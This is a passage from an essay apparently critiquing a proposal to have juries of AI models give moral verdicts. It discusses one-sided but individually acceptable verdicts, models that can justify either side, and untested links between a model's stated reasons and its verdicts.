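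A jury can also be one-sided even when all its verdicts fall within the acceptable range. Suppose it settles 100 disputes over rental deposits in which a reasonable person could side with either party, and finds for the landlord every time. Each verdict is within the range, and the jury has treated similar cases alike, but the tenants have good reason to complain.

The proposal depends mostly on its other parts, which are harder to test. Lazar himself says that an acceptable range is not enough, because current models can easily justify either side of a problem. He wants a coherent agent, whose verdicts on other cases would show whether it takes its own reasons seriously. Yet none of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict.

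Giving reasons is also harder for a jury than for one model. Two of the three jurors who judged the daughter's lie about the car condemned it, but for reasons that the majority rejected, so the panel had no justification to offer her. It could instead publish each juror's opinion, which would show her that most of the jurors think she did wrong but disagree about why.
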